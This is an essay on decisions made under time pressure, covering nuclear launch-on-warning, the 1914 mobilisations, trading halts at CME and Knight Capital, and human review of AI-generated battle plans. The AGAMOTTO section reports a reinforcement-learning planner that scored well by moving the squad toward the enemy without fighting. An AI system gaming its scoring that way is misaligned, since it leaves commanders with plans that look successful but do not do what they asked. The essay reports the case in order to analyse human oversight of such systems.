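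He would rarely be that sure. Suppose that in a calm month the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm that gets past every check is 1 in 10,000. An alarm would be real only 9% of the time. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, an alarm would be real 99% of the time, which is still less certainty than he would need.

M is much larger if the president thinks the attack will kill him and his successors or cut them off from the submarines, because waiting could then mean no retaliation. He might also hope to destroy enemy missiles that have not yet launched. Chambers and colleagues add that the ability to launch quickly makes an attack less likely, since Russia can't count on destroying U.S. missiles in their silos. This is a good reason to have the ability, but it doesn't show that a president should use it once an alarm comes in.

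### The virtual-reality experiment

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit* to see what people would do in the president's place. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington took part between September and December 2021. They wore headsets and played the president during an incoming nuclear strike. They had about 15 minutes to respond, and their advisers offered three ways to retaliate. The simulation ended when an aide displayed the launch codes, without showing participants what happened next.

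In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), a repost of a press report, Kütt said that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three launch options and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

The experiment can't show what a real president would do, because the participants knew that nobody would die and had never received a president's briefings. Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair helped to found, helped to fund and design the project, so it would be useful for someone with different views to repeat the experiment. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which should let other researchers check their reading of the results.

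The list of options may also have influenced the choices. All three involved launching, so participants who wanted to wait had to think of that themselves. Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch". Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they had wanted to hold back but didn't think to ask for an option that wasn't listed.

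In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. About 56% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 American troops, and 48% approved of one that would kill two million. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues later offered people a choice between the two strikes and no strike. The smaller strike became more popular because it looked mild next to the larger one. Post, who once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, thinks that simply listing different options can make nuclear use more likely.

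Presidents since Kennedy have wanted small options to avoid having to choose between a massacre and doing nothing. If Post is right, each small option also makes it easier to choose an attack. These surveys were about using nuclear weapons first in a distant war, so the effect may be weaker or stronger when missiles are heading for Washington. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extends the argument to nuclear strategy in general, which usually assumes that leaders have stable preferences and weigh costs rationally.

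Weiner proposes presenting "do not launch" as prominently as the other options, which would take almost no effort. Chambers and colleagues say the process should not press a president to decide, so officials who agree with them should have little reason to object to this change.

### Giving the president more time

Most other proposals would remove the deadline, add a second person, or make waiting less dangerous.

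| Proposal | When it would help most | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stop relying on launch on warning | A false alarm | An enemy might be more tempted to strike first |
| Require a second person's consent | A president who wants to strike first without good reason | It could delay a response to a real attack |
| Make forces and communications harder to destroy | Any attack, real or false | It is expensive and takes years |

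Blair wanted to end launch on warning, scrap the silo missiles, and leave retaliation to submarines that can wait months for an order. Chambers and colleagues object that without the silos, an enemy could hope to destroy American strategic forces by hitting a few targets instead of hundreds. The enemy would have to find the submarines at sea, which Chambers and colleagues say no country can now do, so their objection depends on how long submarines can stay hidden.

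A milder proposal, de-alerting, would keep the missiles but make them slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately. The Obama administration considered reducing alert levels in 2010 but decided against it. One objection is that in a crisis, both sides might race to get their missiles ready, and the side that was ahead would have a reason to attack before the other finished. Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) surveys the long dispute over de-alerting.

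Brown and Lewis's proposal avoids the race by changing the president's guidance and leaving the missiles as they are. The president would tell the military to plan and practise on the assumption that retaliation comes days after an attack. Planners would have to write options that still work on the third day, and officers would get used to a president who waits. Of all the proposals, this one makes the fullest use of the president's authority, because he would use it when he has time to think. The obvious weakness is that a later president could reverse the guidance, or planners could quietly ignore it, as some did with earlier guidance.

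A president could also "decide under attack", which means deciding during the attack to retaliate but ordering the military to do so later. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this approach because of worries about deterrence and reassuring allies.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman made the best-known proposal for involving someone besides the president in a launch order. Before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. At present, officers can ask questions and must refuse an illegal order, but Blair doubted that they could stop one in time. Strategic Command receives the launch order at the same time as the crews, so it would almost certainly be too late to cancel it.

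The Betts and Waxman rule would not apply when missiles are already on their way, and extending it to that case would probably achieve little. If two people each have a 10% chance of believing a false alarm and judge independently, both will believe it only 1% of the time, but the chance stays close to 10% if they listen to the same officer describe the same screen. In a discussion reported by CSIS, participants worried that such rules would also slow the response to a real attack and reduce allies' confidence. These worries matter much less when no attack is under way, because there is no deadline.

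Both camps support making the forces and communications harder to destroy. Blair wanted to prioritize protecting the command network over new weapons, and Chambers and colleagues put hardening among their most important recommendations. It lowers M, the loss from waiting. Better sensors would help less, because the missiles' flight time limits how long the president has to decide, and even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. Chambers and colleagues also want senior advisers to rehearse, since most have had very little exposure to this kind of decision. If the president is too busy, a former politician or a close friend could play his role.

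Major change looks unlikely soon. The Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in November 2024, although in one poll 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with it. Dumbacher expects few changes to the rules for retaliation. She thinks limits on striking first are more achievable, but the bills in Congress have attracted few supporters.

### Artificial intelligence and human control

In 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the agreement while in government, says that U.S. policy also rules out handing the decision to a machine.

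Both commitments concern the final decision. Dumbacher expects AI to be used earlier in the process, for planning, combining intelligence and possibly early warning. A president would still give the order, but software might already have classified signals as missiles and selected the option that fitted them best. She considers false information the main danger and notes that good training data for early warning is hard to produce. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a model would have to be trained on tests and simulations.

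The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop on how human and machine biases interact in a nuclear crisis. Participants used a prototype simulation that gave them uncertain information and AI-assisted advice. The organisers concluded that such systems may offer speed and precision but also introduce new forms of bias. A workshop with a prototype can't show how large the effect of these biases would be in a real command centre.

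A promise of human control over nuclear launch would be stronger if it also covered the attack warning. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree protects the president from a false alarm only if the same error can't affect both. If one AI model interpreted both the satellite and radar data, a single error could look like two independent confirmations. To prevent this, governments could keep AI out of at least one of the two channels and have the briefing officer tell the president which one.

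## Changing or stopping a prepared plan once it has begun

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. Most other plans take hours or days to carry out, so a leader still has time to change or stop them. Whether she can use that time depends on what her planners have prepared. In the summer of 1914, the emperors of Russia and Germany each tried to change a mobilisation at the last moment, and each went back to his generals' plan within about a day.

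Mobilisation meant calling up reservists, bringing units to full strength and sending them to the frontier by rail, on a timetable that staff officers had worked out in peacetime. The crisis began on 28 June, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria blamed Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria, and France backed Russia.

### The Tsar's two orders

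*Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) follows the telegrams that Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II sent each other as the crisis grew. The historian Marc Trachtenberg covers the military measures of the same days in his essay for *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Together they give most of this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia's government decides on secret preparations for mobilising |
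| 28 July | Austria declares war on Serbia; Nicholas refuses a general mobilisation but allows a partial one against Austria |
| 29 July | Nicholas signs the order for general mobilisation, then cancels it that evening |
| 30 July, 1:20 a.m. | Nicholas telegraphs the Kaiser to explain the measures already in force |
| 30 July, 3 a.m. | The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, tells Austria to accept a negotiated settlement |
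| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia telegraphs the order for general mobilisation |
| Night of 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop |
| 1 August, afternoon | With no reply from Russia, the Kaiser agrees to mobilise |

Tsar Nicholas wanted to put pressure on Austria without provoking Germany, and partial mobilisation seemed to let him do both. His chief of staff, General Yanushkevich, objected that it would make a general mobilisation harder later, according to Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March*, a popular retelling. Nicholas kept to partial mobilisation overnight, but the next afternoon his foreign minister, Sazonov, and the generals talked him out of it.

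The cancellation on 29 July shows that a ruler could still stop a mobilisation if he acted before the telegrams went out. By 31 July it was much harder. In a telegram that day, collected in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Nicholas told the Kaiser that it was "technically impossible" to stop, but promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued.

Germany could not easily accept that promise. Its war plan relied on mobilising faster than Russia, so that most of the army could defeat France before turning east. A Russian army could mobilise and then wait behind its own frontier, but each day of preparation reduced the head start Germany was counting on. Nicholas made this worse when he tried to reassure the Kaiser in his telegram of 30 July, explaining that he had decided on the current measures five days earlier, purely for defence. The Kaiser,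 who thought he had been mediating, concluded that Russia had a five-day lead.

The telegrams are useful for showing what each government told the other, and when, but they are poor evidence of what the Kaiser himself wanted, because Bethmann wrote at least the first one and was already thinking about who would be blamed for a war. As Žukas recounts, the historian Fritz Fischer dismissed the Kaiser's efforts as theatre, while Luigi Albertini thought the exchange affected real decisions.

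Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff and a nephew of the nineteenth-century chief of the same name, had seen much of this coming. In a memorandum of 28 July, printed in Moltke (1922), *Erinnerungen, Briefe, Dokumente 1877-1916*, he set out the steps he expected:

1. Austria has mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia is preparing twelve. Austria will have to mobilise the rest of its army to protect itself.
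2. A clash between Austria and Russia then becomes unavoidable, and Germany must mobilise to support its ally.
3. Russia mobilises its remaining districts and says that Germany is attacking it.
4. France enters the war to support Russia.

In his memorandum, Moltke wrote that only something close to a miracle could prevent a war that would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades, and that Germany's military position was getting worse every day. He was partly arguing for acting soon, so the memorandum isn't a neutral forecast, but he plainly knew that the plans led to such a war.

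### The Kaiser turns east

Late on the afternoon of 1 August, just after the Kaiser had signed the mobilisation order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. In one account, Britain was offering to guarantee French neutrality. In another, which the encyclopedia article *Helmuth von Moltke the Younger* attributes to the historian John Keegan, the Kaiser believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Either way, he saw a chance to fight only Russia, and he wanted to send the army east.

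Moltke had already left the palace with the signed order. According to *1914 Recalled*, a newspaper account from 1921, a messenger caught up with him and asked him to come back. Moltke gave the order to his aide, told him to start the advance, and returned. The Kaiser said they would have to countermand it, and Moltke refused. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, he argued that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

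The Kaiser then bypassed Moltke and ordered the army to stop an hour's march short of the frontier. At ten that evening he sent for Moltke again. By then London had made clear there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let the western plan go ahead.

Moltke's widow, Eliza, who published his papers, wrote that he had accepted his post in 1905 only on condition that the Kaiser would not interfere in military command. The Kaiser kept to this condition in manoeuvres for years but broke it on the first day of war. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's theory of informal authority would predict the breach, since a superior's promise not to interfere is weakest when the stakes are unusually high. But after years without practice, the two men did not know how to change the plan together. Eliza von Moltke was defending her husband's reputation, and the newspaper account also closely follows Moltke's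 side, so these sources can't show which man was reasonable.

Sources conflict on whether Germany had a plan for the eastern attack that Moltke said was impossible. HistoryNet reports that the General Staff had drawn up such a plan, but according to *Helmuth von Moltke the Younger*, none remained by July 1914. Both could be true if the planners had stopped updating an earlier eastern plan. In that case, the Kaiser was asking for an option that his staff had let lapse, and he may not have known it was gone.

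Hermann von Staabs, a general who had earlier run the General Staff's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that the railways could have moved four of Germany's seven western armies to the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend against France. Staabs had professional pride at stake and was calculating on paper a decade later, with no enemy or confused reservists to deal with. His figures suggest that "impossible" was too strong, though they don't show that the armies would have arrived fit to fight. A single order was enough to stop the army for a few hours. Nobody could have turned it round that evening, but with two weeks and a willing staff it might have been feasible.

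### Did the timetables decide?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1963 that railway timetables had imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. He argued that each army had fixed its train movements years in advance, so nobody could alter one part without disrupting the rest, and no general staff dared to start late. Much of the evidence fits his argument. Russia's generals resisted a partial mobilisation, Moltke resisted turning the German army east, and on 31 July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every 24 hours of delay.

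Levy (1986) describes the problem more generally in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*. A large organisation acts mostly through routines, which are procedures it has written and practised beforehand, and a mobilisation plan is an enormous routine. This explains how a plan can restrict a ruler without anyone disobeying him. He can order the routine or refuse it, but he can't get a different one at short notice. Nicholas and Wilhelm both wanted something in between, but their staffs had no prepared alternative that they were willing to recommend.

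Holger Herwig calls Taylor's argument "specious" in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (Herwig, 2011). He points out that perhaps five to ten people in each capital decided on war, and that the generals' demands had no effect until the political leaders agreed. Austria's chief of staff had been urging war for years without success. Russia's constitution gave the Tsar alone the right to declare war, and Germany's put the army under the Kaiser's command. Both monarchs at one point said no and then let their advisers change their minds.

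This is strong evidence about formal authority but weaker evidence about real authority, because it shows who approved the decision but not what alternatives they had. Taylor was wrong if he meant that the timetables determined the decision for war, but they do help explain why the choices were so stark.

Trachtenberg argues that the leaders understood what they were starting. Russia's ministers kept their preparations of 24 and 25 July secret, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended using "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready. Jarausch (1969) writes in *The Illusion of Limited War* that Bethmann, in Berlin, knowingly took a "calculated risk", which failed when Russia ordered general mobilisation.

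Trachtenberg accepts much of the argument that mobilisation cut the diplomacy short. Bethmann's 3 a.m. telegram to Vienna came only 15 hours before Russia's general mobilisation, and on the 29th Britain had also begun to press seriously for a settlement. But he adds that fear of war had made the governments start negotiating in earnest. Bethmann changed course after he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, so without the military measures the late diplomacy might not have happened.

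A rough calculation shows how far the timetables alone could have justified refusing to wait. Let W be the harm that a general war would do to a country, D the extra harm from entering that war a day late, and r the chance that one more day of talks would prevent it. Waiting is better when r is above D/(D + W), by the same reasoning as for answering a possible attack. If the war would be 1,000 times as bad as losing Joffre's 20 kilometres, a government should wait even if r is only one in 500. Moltke would have put D much higher, because his plan depended on beating France quickly. But even if W is only ten times D, waiting is better whenever r is above about 9%.

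A tight timetable gives a government a good reason to hurry only if it has almost given up on peace, thinks delay could lose it the war, or doesn't much mind fighting. Van Evera (1984) helps to explain why delay seemed so dangerous. Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win short, decisive wars, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had in fact strengthened the defence. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, argues that Germany's leaders preferred a continental war in 1914 to a later one against a stronger Russia. If Copeland is right, the order of the mobilisations matters little, and a more flexible timetable would have helped only governments that wanted to use it. Historians still disagree about whether he is right, and the railway evidence can't settle the question.

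### Five seconds in Chicago

No one can test what would have followed a three-day halt at the frontier on 1 August 1914. Financial markets offer better evidence about stopping, because exchanges record events to the second and can halt trading automatically.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, U.S. share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index, and, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, gave the job to an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This pre-approved plan relied on a badly chosen condition. Heavy volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but in a panic it can mean that frightened traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm then sells faster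 when it should slow down.

The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By then, all the sellers who wanted to get out of the market, rather than trade in and out of it, had sold about 80,000, while the corresponding buyers had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange group CME stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise.

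The pause didn't stop the fund manager's plan. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before. The price rose anyway because everyone else's behaviour had changed. In a joint report, reproduced in part in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) concluded that a pause gives people time to rethink their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

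A five-second pause gives people almost no time to rethink anything, so most of its immediate benefit must have come through the machines. The pause may not have caused the recovery, since prices that had fallen so far so fast might have bounced back anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major piece of news. A few seconds may be enough to break the cycle if a programming quirk is driving the price down, but if a war has broken out, traders need time to find out what has happened.

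Halting one market also did not protect the others. As the E-Mini recovered, trading in many individual shares broke down. Some trades went through at "stub quotes", the absurd prices dealers post when they have to quote something but don't expect anyone to accept. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling share, but no other exchange used it. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this made matters worse, because sellers facing a slowdown on one exchange could send their orders to a faster one, where there might be even fewer buyers.

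The SEC and the exchanges therefore introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share on every U.S. market at once. Under the first version, a 2010 pilot programme, if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

A market-wide pause does little to help a firm whose own software is out of control. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares, lost more than $460 million from orders it sent in 45 minutes. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account.

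Knight was updating the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg began sending out smaller orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders were complete.

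From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

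Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing at the market open, in an account with a $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could see the plan running but had no quick, agreed way to interrupt it.

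Knight Capital's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The fault was in the previous version, so this seemingly cautious rollback reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and the bad orders multiplied.

The SEC found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from leaving the firm if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appears to have the wrong price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Knight's main monitoring tool covered only completed trades. The firm paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013)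 called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive had signed in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed a report in support. The certification confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and none of the nine noticed that this wasn't what the rule requires. A regulator can use such a signature to identify who is responsible, but not to establish whether anyone has checked that the controls work.

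### Designing a way to stop

A halt is easiest to carry out when it needs no new plan. The Kaiser could stop his army with one order because holding it an hour short of the frontier required no new trains. During CME's pause, traders only had to wait. Knight tried to diagnose and repair its system before stopping it, and lost an average of more than $10 million a minute while it did so. Disconnecting the system first would have let the technicians work on the problem without a deadline.

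Stopping has to be safe, though. A convoy told to halt where it is may halt on the bridge that the captain is about to blow up. Planners can mark places in advance where a unit can wait for an hour or a day without much harm, much as they mark decision points. They also need to work out what else must stop at the same time. If the convoy halts but nobody tells the captain, he may destroy the bridge on schedule and leave the convoy on the wrong side.

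Reversing a plan, unlike halting it, is a new operation that can fail in its own way. Knight could have taken one server offline, restored the old code and sent it a test order, which would have revealed the fault at once without losing any money. An army can't rehearse with its whole railway system, but its staff can work through a reversal on paper every year and have a few units try it. If Moltke's staff had done this with an eastern deployment, he could have told the Kaiser how many days the change would take and what it would risk, instead of calling it impossible.

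Somebody also has to be allowed to stop the plan, and to know that they are. The person who notices the problem first is often junior and may not understand the cause. Suppose three people are watching a system, each with a 60% chance of recognising a real fault and a 1% chance on any given day of seeing one that isn't there. If any of them can stop the system, they will catch 94% of faults but stop it by mistake on about 3% of days. If all three must agree, they will hardly ever stop it by mistake, but they will catch only 22% of faults. These figures assume that they judge independently, which people looking at the same screen rarely do. A firm can let any one of them stop the system if a false stop does little harm. It should not punish the person who stops it by mistake, or the other two will learn to wait for proof.

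A false stop can be expensive and still be worth risking if it might prevent a much larger loss. Suppose that disconnecting Knight's router for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business if nothing was wrong. Leaving it connected during the fault cost about $100 million every ten minutes. Disconnecting it was then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault was above about 1%, and the thousands of unexplained trades on the screen put the chance far above that. Staff can't do this calculation during a crisis, partly because they don't yet know how bad the fault is. Their managers can do it beforehand and give them a simple rule, such as disconnecting whenever an account passes its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute.

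Where stopping a plan would do serious harm, it may be better to reduce that harm in advance. Joffre estimated that, under the plans of 1914, each day of French delay would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. An army with stronger defences near the frontier would have lost less ground by waiting, and its government would have needed less evidence to justify the wait.

Planners also have to decide what happens when the halt ends. CME's pause ended automatically after five seconds, which suits a market because most of the disturbances that trigger a halt turn out to be brief. If a plan could do irreversible harm, it is safer for the halt to last until a named person orders a restart. But even a long halt is of limited use if there is only one plan to go back to. The Kaiser's order held the army for a few hours on 1 August, and nobody seems to have used that time to prepare another plan.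 When the hope of British neutrality disappeared, the plan for attacking in the west was still the only one ready.

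## Reviewing military plans that AI produces in seconds

The Kaiser's planners could not have prepared another plan in a few hours, but software can now draft thousands of small tactical plans in an hour. A commander who uses it will probably have enough options but can easily run out of time to read them.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see how much AI could help its battle managers. Battle managers match aircraft and weapons to targets during a fight.

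In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's official account of DASH-2, Henley writes that six company teams and one Air Force team took part. The developers watched crews choose the best available weapon for each target without AI, and had two weeks to build software to help them. The Air Force then compared people using the software with people working without it.

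Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the figures that Major General Robert Claude reported afterwards. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would have needed some expertise to notice them.

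The official account sounds more favourable, since Henley calls the software's accuracy "on par" with people's. Both descriptions can be right, because people also make unworkable plans. Henley says that in one case 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

DASH-3, later that year, set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve them. The results appear in Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and were much better for the software:

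| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about eight seconds, not all workable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options viable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's options viable |

The Air Force itself judged which options were viable. Its published account leaves out the standard it applied, the number of options it judged, the names of the companies and the scores of the other tools. The missing scores matter because the best of several scores is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each submitted 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being right, the top scorer would average about 91%. Luck of that size can't explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to score somewhat lower next time.

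The comparison was also hard on the human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, but people forgot parts of it while planning. The company behind the 97% tool reformatted all the data in advance so that its software could read it. In a real operation, somebody would have to keep doing that as reports came in.

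The organisers didn't fully simulate weather either. Instead, people announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. So DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude had described.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units could carry out. If the other 12 steps take people two hours, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one minute saves about 13% of the total time. The tools are more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since, so newer software could probably do better on many of these steps, though people still read at the same speed.

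### A squad that wouldn't fight

The Army has a system at a much earlier stage. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype that would let the leader of a small unit test a plan in a simulator or ask for a new one. Corbett, who works at the Army Cyber Institute, tried it on a squad of about ten soldiers attacking an enemy squad near a mock village in California. The software ran on an ordinary high-end computer and had six hours to produce a result, because leaders at this level often have only hours to plan.

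The AI learned by trial and error, earning points for useful actions and losing them for harmful ones. Five versions finished in two and a half to four hours. None met the measure of success, and in four of them the squad killed nobody.

Corbett attributes this to the software settling too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring could have led to this, because a squad could earn a good score by walking toward the enemy and never fighting. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. Every decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, which could add up to 10 points over a run of 5,000 steps. The basic version averaged 7.75 points without killing anyone.

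A reviewer who saw only the score might have approved that plan. Whoever wrote the scoring rules had more influence over the result than the leader who asked for an attack. Corbett now wants the software to start from the leader's own plan and look for improvements. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would let the leader decide more of the plan.

It is hard to tell how typical either project is. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) report in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions and commercial secrecy keep most evaluations of such systems from the public.

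### A hundred hours of reading

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A reviewer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read 6,000. To read them in one hour, she could spend only 0.6 seconds on each.

Review time per item is the time available to reviewers divided by the number of items they must approve:

Review time per item = (reviewers × time each has) / items to approve

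Ten reviewers would have six seconds for each option, and it would take 100 reviewers to allow a minute for each. At a minute each, the three options that people produced in 16 minutes would take only three minutes to read.

The 6,000 solutions answer only 20 problems, about 300 for each, and a commander will use only one per problem, so nobody has to approve them all. If the software shows her only the solution it ranks highest for each problem, she can spend three minutes on each in an hour, instead of 0.6 seconds. That is enough time to read all 20 plans properly, but the software will already have rejected the other 5,980.

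Ohlund sees the surplus of options as an advantage, because a headquarters can explore many, carry out a few and keep the rest available as the situation changes. But if the chosen plan fails and the commander has to turn to the next one on the list, she may be reading it for the first time.

### Sampling, ranking, filters and batches

Reviewers who can't read everything have several ways to cope. Each gives real authority to someone different:

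| Method | With 6,000 plans and one hour | Who gains real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Read 60 plans chosen at random | Whoever built the planning software |
| Rank | Read the top plan for each of 20 problems | Whoever wrote the scoring formula |
| Filter | Discard plans that break set rules | Whoever wrote the rules |
| Approve in batches | Approve 60 batches of 100 plans | Whoever grouped the plans and summarised each batch |

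A sample can show how good the software is in general, but it can't find every bad plan. If 180 of the 6,000 plans (3%) are bad, a reviewer who reads a sample of 60 will find about two of them. If she finds none, the true share could still be as high as 5%, or 300 bad plans. If a rare but disastrous error affects six of the 6,000, her sample will miss it about 94% of the time. Sampling is most useful when she can stop the software after a bad result.

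Ranking gives her a short list, but its quality depends on the formula. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe a Swedish system that places a battalion's platoons on a map and simulates the resulting battles. With ten platoons it examines about 4,500 placements in under eight minutes. It scores each by the enemy strength that survives and could break through, and by the friendly strength that remains:

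Score = 1.1 × enemy strength left − 0.2 × friendly strength left

The system selects the plan with the lowest score, so it will give up five units of its own side's strength to destroy one more unit of the enemy's. A commander who must stop a breakthrough whatever the losses may accept that trade, but one who needs her battalion again tomorrow may not. A commander can't tell from reading the selected plan which trade the scoring formula led to.

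A top-ranked plan can also be worse than a typical one in ways the formula doesn't measure. The Swedish simulation ignores terrain and weather. If a road is short but muddy, plans that use it will look fast and rank high. Searching through more plans increases the chance of finding one that scores well because of the formula's mistakes.

Schubert and colleagues also point out that a commander who sees only the top-ranked plan can only accept or reject it, which leaves little room for her expertise and may lead her to ignore the system. If she sees the ten best plans, they may be nearly identical. Schubert and colleagues therefore group similar plans and show her the ten best groups. In an hour, she can spend six minutes on each group and compare plans that really differ. She also gets some idea of how much choice she has. In one test with seven platoons, only two of 51 groups contained a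 plan that would win.

Filters work well against faults that somebody has anticipated. Suppose 30% of the 6,000 plans are bad, as in Henley's example, and a filter removes 90% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. The share of bad plans falls from 30% to about 4%. But reading the remaining 4,170 plans would still take nearly 70 hours, so she needs another method as well. The filter also can't use information it doesn't have, so if nobody has entered the cloud forecast, it won't reject a plan that relies on a clear sky.

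Approving plans in batches saves the most time but offers the least protection. If 3% of plans are bad, a batch of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who approved 60 such batches in an hour would approve at least one bad plan in about 57 of them. Batch approval makes sense only when one bad plan does little harm or someone can correct it later.

A commander can keep much of her authority under any of these methods if she sets the formula or rules herself and tests them on past cases. White recommends that commanders set the thresholds of "predict-act" systems themselves. However, the commander has to do this work beforehand, and understanding what a formula will favour can take longer than judging a single plan.

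### Do people in a hurry trust the machine too much?

A reviewer with little time can agree with the software without really checking its plan. Stephen Rice and David Keller found in *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure* (2009) that people followed an automated aid more often when they had less time. This can be sensible, since a person who has had no chance to look at the evidence may do better to accept a reliable aid's advice.

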